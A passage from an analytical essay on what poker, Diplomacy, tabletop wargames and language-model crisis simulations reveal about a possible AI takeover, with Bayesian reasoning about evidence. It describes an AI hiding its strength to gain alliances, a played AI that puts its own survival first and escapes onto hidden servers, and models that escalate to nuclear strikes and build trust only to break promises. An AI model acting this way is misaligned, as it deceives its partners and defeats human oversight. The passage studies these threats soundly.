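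Suppose, with invented numbers, that any four players who cooperate can eliminate the other two. Four humans who did this and then played on as equals could each expect 15,000 chips. If three humans allied with the AI instead, they would then face a better player, which might win 40% of the time while each human won 20%. The AI could expect 24,000 chips and each human only 12,000. To compete with the all-human alliance for partners, the AI would have to give each of the three another 3,000, which would leave it with 15,000 and no advantage.

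The AI would keep the advantage if the humans underestimated its skill, because they would then accept the alliance without being paid extra. It would also keep some of the advantage if they trusted its promises more than each other's. If they didn't trust it at all, they would leave it out and it would lose everything. The humans' alliance isn't secure either, because the human they exclude can offer to replace one of the four for slightly fewer chips. Every deal therefore gives someone a reason to propose another.

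Pluribus would probably do badly, because it can't talk and would have no part in any deal. An AI that could bargain and hide its strength might do very well. The three rule changes make the outcome depend on agreements, visibility and talk, none of which mattered much in the original matches. They also make the game much closer to Diplomacy than to ordinary poker. An AI win under these rules would be far better evidence for the argument from poker than another win under the old ones, though the game would still lack growing resources and moves that nobody had listed in advance.

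### The features side by side

The last column of the table gives the likely effect of replacing the games' version of each feature with the world's.

| Feature | Six-player poker | Diplomacy | A contest with AI | Whom the mismatch favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Forbidden | Allowed but unenforced, with breaches in plain view | Mostly unenforced, with breaches often hidden | Humans compared with poker, probably the AI compared with Diplomacy |
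| Visibility | Equal stacks, known bot | All units visible, AI sometimes hidden | Strength and identity both partly hidden | AI |
| Resources | Equal and fixed | Nearly equal, fixed total | Very unequal, growing with technology | Humans at first, then whoever grows faster |
| Payoffs and endings | Running score, reversible losses | Sole winner or equal draw | No final score, all may gain or lose, takeover may be permanent | Unclear |
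| Rules | Closed | Closed orders, open talk | Open | Humans early, AI later |
| Talk | Almost none | Can change plans | Can also change what people want | AI |

One feature can outweigh the other five, so adding up the entries in the last column would be a mistake. For example, if humans could switch the AI off whenever they liked, its skill at persuasion would matter only for persuading them not to.

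### How far a result should move a forecast

Even a game that matches the world on some of these features may tell us little about a hypothesis if we would have expected the same result whether the hypothesis was true or false. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favors a hypothesis, is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. We multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis before the result by this ratio to get the odds we should give it afterwards.

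In this example, which uses invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) to the hypothesis that a superhuman AI could take power from a humanity that was divided but free to form alliances. Then a program beats professionals at six-player poker with collusion banned. She would have given the program a 95% chance of winning if the hypothesis were true. If it were false because alliances would save humanity, she would still have given the program a 90% chance, since the poker players weren't allowed to form alliances.

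The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264 and her probability from 20% to 20.9%. The result hardly changes her forecast, even if it is a great achievement in computer science, because it was likely under both hypotheses.

Suppose instead that an AI plays the version with private talks, side payments and elimination, and that the humans know which player it is. She gives the AI a 60% chance of winning if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false. A win has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her probability that the hypothesis is true to about 43%. A loss has a ratio of 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, and lowers it to about 11%. This experiment is worth running because either result would change her estimate.

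She also shouldn't multiply her odds by the same small ratio every time a program wins at ordinary poker. After the first win has shown that the program is good at poker, the next nine are almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so their ratios are close to 1. Multiplying by 1.06 for all ten wins would wrongly raise her probability from 20% to about 30%.

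## Simulations that put an AI among states

Even a poker game with deals and eliminations would leave out most of what governments and AI companies can do. Some researchers have designed exercises to resemble the contest more closely, with roles for presidents, companies and sometimes an AI. Others have put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded what the models do in a crisis.

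### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which people act out a developing crisis and a referee decides what follows from their choices. One example is Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. It typically has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI, and takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a turn works.

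1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret.
3. The referee works out the results of everyone's choices at once, taking into account each team's military, diplomatic and cyber strength, and sometimes rolling dice.

For example, the team playing China might sign a treaty to slow its research and, in the same turn, send hackers to copy an American company's model.

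A simulation that puts an AI among states resembles world politics more closely than poker or Diplomacy does. Players can secretly break agreements, technology makes them stronger as the game goes on, and they aren't limited to a fixed list of moves. But the rules of such an open game can't cover everything, so a referee has to decide, for example, whether a hacking attempt succeeds.

### When someone plays the AI

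*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote it, also runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players. According to its *About Us* page, it has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

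In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. About a dozen people took part, with roles including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler began by rolling dice to determine his AI's goals, and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

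The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with the development of superintelligence. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Cyberattacks happen in every run, and in a few the players start a world war. The project does not report how often the AI gained control or how often the humans united against it, and there are only anecdotes about both.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a participant's account of the most relevant simulation, an exercise in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI rebelled openly, and the human players shut AI down worldwide and unplugged all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. In the discussion afterwards, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they considered the game lost.

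As the argument from alliances predicts, these players recognized the threat and united against it, but they still thought they had lost. Nobody played out the hidden AI's defeat of the world. The loss was a judgement by well-informed people about what would happen next, and another group might have judged differently. The author also thinks the humans hurt their chances by unplugging every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. That left them in the situation where Christiano most expects his strategy-stealing assumption to fail.

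Another player has described two games with opposite results. In the first, an unusually cautious US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, only China's government was that cautious, and the AIs won easily. China failed to win support for its proposals even from economic partners such as Brazil, which bandwagoned with the United States because they were afraid to oppose it. By late in the second game, every important leader relied on AI advisers, and the AIs exploited each quarrel among the humans. We can't tell from a handful of such stories how humans typically respond in these games.

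### Races between human players

Gruetzemacher, Avin and a third colleague refereed 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. Nobody plays the AI, and if a team finishes the most advanced kind of system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. The game therefore can't show an AI recruiting allies or hiding its strength, but it does show what people do while building one.

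The teams mostly raced each other to develop AI. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously and then neglected it themselves. American companies usually sided with the US government and Chinese companies with China's, so the four teams tended to form two blocs. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one did, the referee secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat.

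In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. This is the balancing that the argument from alliances relies on, but the players directed it at other humans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved the ending, partly because it destroyed safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry. Countries could therefore be good at combining against whoever is ahead and still be bad at restraining AI, if people see the leader as the country that owns the best system rather than the system itself.

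No team that had finished the most advanced kind of AI delayed using it because of safety concerns, although the referee explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. This is more troubling because the players were probably more worried about AI than most real leaders. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. But the game set conditions for victory and nobody's life was at stake, so waiting may have looked like giving up a win. Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

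This evidence is only a little firmer than the anecdotes. It comes from the memories of three referees, with written notes for 17 of the 43 games, so their findings mostly use words like "often" rather than counts. The referees also report that the players representing China were usually more responsible and predictable than those representing the United States. None of the games took place in China, and the players were mostly from Europe and the United States, so this finding is better evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

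### Language models as national leaders

When programs play all the parts, researchers can run a simulation many more times and change one detail at a time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine language models advise Alpha, an imaginary state with nuclear weapons, in a dispute with Beta, which has none. Each model chooses a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Every model sees the same earlier moves, and only the language of the instructions varies.

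Several models refused to reply when the researchers asked directly whether Alpha should launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a simulation may therefore differ from the advice it would give an official who asked about a real war.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

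Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, which counts twice because the model played both sides. The table shows how many times out of 14 each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened or began all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
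| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 had twice chosen a less extreme nuclear action, which the software then escalated.

These rates are very high compared with history, since states have used nuclear weapons in only one war. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minor one to total surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The scoring may also have contributed. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a player that conceded came closer to defeat and received nothing for keeping the peace.

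GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini, relied on this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference. The example shows how an AI can behave well for a long time in one situation and very differently in another, even without intending to deceive anyone.

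Claude's promises followed a different pattern. At low stakes, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a conflict had become more serious, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as deliberately building trust to exploit it later. An AI that treated human allies this way could remain a popular partner until a conflict became serious, and then break its promises to them.

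Payne did not have human experts play the same games. He cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Developers have released much more capable models since both studies, and these may behave differently.

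Payne's games have only two sides, so they can't show whether other states would unite against an aggressor. They are relevant to a takeover mainly because governments may consult language models during one. If several governments consulted similar models about how to deal with each other, and all got the advice never to concede anything, they might find it harder to form a coalition.

### Where the outcomes come from

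Some results of a tabletop exercise come from the players, such as the decision in Washington to unplug the servers. These choices are evidence about people, though the people were playing a game. Other results come from the designers and the referee, such as whether a copy of the AI could survive on a few computers, and the referee's rulings show only what the referee believes.

In Intelligence Rising, several teams often finish an advanced AI in the same turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and the game ends badly if any system is unsafe. Under this rule, a world with more AIs is more dangerous. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that three are all safe is only 51%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein believe that more AIs would make the world safer, because they expect some of them to protect humanity. If the referee agreed with them, the same moves could end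 well.

Other findings also depend on the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments were slow to react and that companies outpaced them. They explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. This is a reasonable assumption about the real world, but the game can't confirm it. The game can show only that players in government roles rarely acted early enough to keep companies from racing ahead.

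Another difficulty is that a human plays the AI. Adler admits that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that a real one would probably have had better plans. On its own, this would make the exercises underestimate the AI. But the referee may overcompensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed because the AI is supposed to be brilliant. If Adler says that his AI persuades a general to hand over some launch codes, the referee has to judge the attempt without seeing any persuasion. The two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

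Organizers could reduce the problem by giving the AI's side real advantages. Five experts could play the AI together, with twice as long to think as everyone else and permission to read the other teams' private notes. If the AI's side did much better with these advantages than without them, skill and information would seem to matter a great deal in that scenario, though the experts would still fall short of a superintelligence. Organizers could also have a language model write a message and let the player who receives it decide what to do, instead of asking the referee whether it is persuasive.

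Some organizers have already used an AI as a player. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame from November 2025 in which an AI played a hostile state against NATO defence attachés during an imaginary crisis in the Arctic. The institute wanted to know whether the AI could imitate a government credibly. To test the takeover arguments, the AI would need to play an AI, with its own goals and the freedom to choose its partners.

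### What wargames can answer

Wargame designers answer most of these criticisms by saying that a game was never meant to show how likely an outcome is. Peter Perla, whose book *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard introduction to the field, has long held that games are for exploring how people make decisions, not for calculating results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a review by Bartels (2020) that lists four uses of games in policy work, none of which is estimating probabilities. Games can draw out how experts understand a problem, show how decisions change when conditions change, turn up new options, and test whether players meet some standard.

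Suppose the designers' dice give the AI harmful goals in two-thirds of games, and the referee lets half of all harmful AIs escape whatever the humans do. The AI will then win about a third of the time. After 30 games with ten AI wins, a statistician would estimate the long-run rate at between about 16% and 50%. A thousand more games would narrow this range, but only around the one-third rate that the designers' rules set in advance.

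The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, gave the best-known argument for playing anyway. Nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent with different interests may think of them. In one run of the AI 2027 exercise, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with humanity's, but they refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. A planner who assumed that any hostile AI would improve itself as fast as possible would learn something from that game, even if it happened only once. The planner would still need to work out whether a real AI would reason this way.

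This defence works only as long as people don't treat the outcomes as forecasts, and it is hard not to after spending an afternoon playing through one. The *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began, lists making advanced AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among the game's purposes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI. If they noticed a motive for attack that they had overlooked, they had good reason to change their minds. They had much less reason if they were reacting to how often wars broke out, because they had written the rules themselves.

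These exercises, then, can help show what humans would do in a takeover and what they might forget. The players in Washington learned that it can take months to switch everything off and that they might want some AIs left running. A separate series of games by the research organization RAND could answer similar questions about the American government. Its players act as the president's senior security advisers and have to recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) says the series is meant to help understand how the United States should prepare. Everyone in these games advises the same president, so the games can show where advisers disagree or lack information, but not whether rival governments would unite.

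With enough groups of players, researchers could also compare how people choose under different conditions. For example, 40 groups could play the same crisis, in which the AI secretly offers every government a comfortable place in the world it intends to build. Governments in only half of the groups would have inspectors who could discover such deals. If far fewer governments accepted when there were inspectors, this would be useful evidence about how to hold a coalition together. The game could stop once every government had answered, so the result wouldn't depend on a referee's view of who would win.
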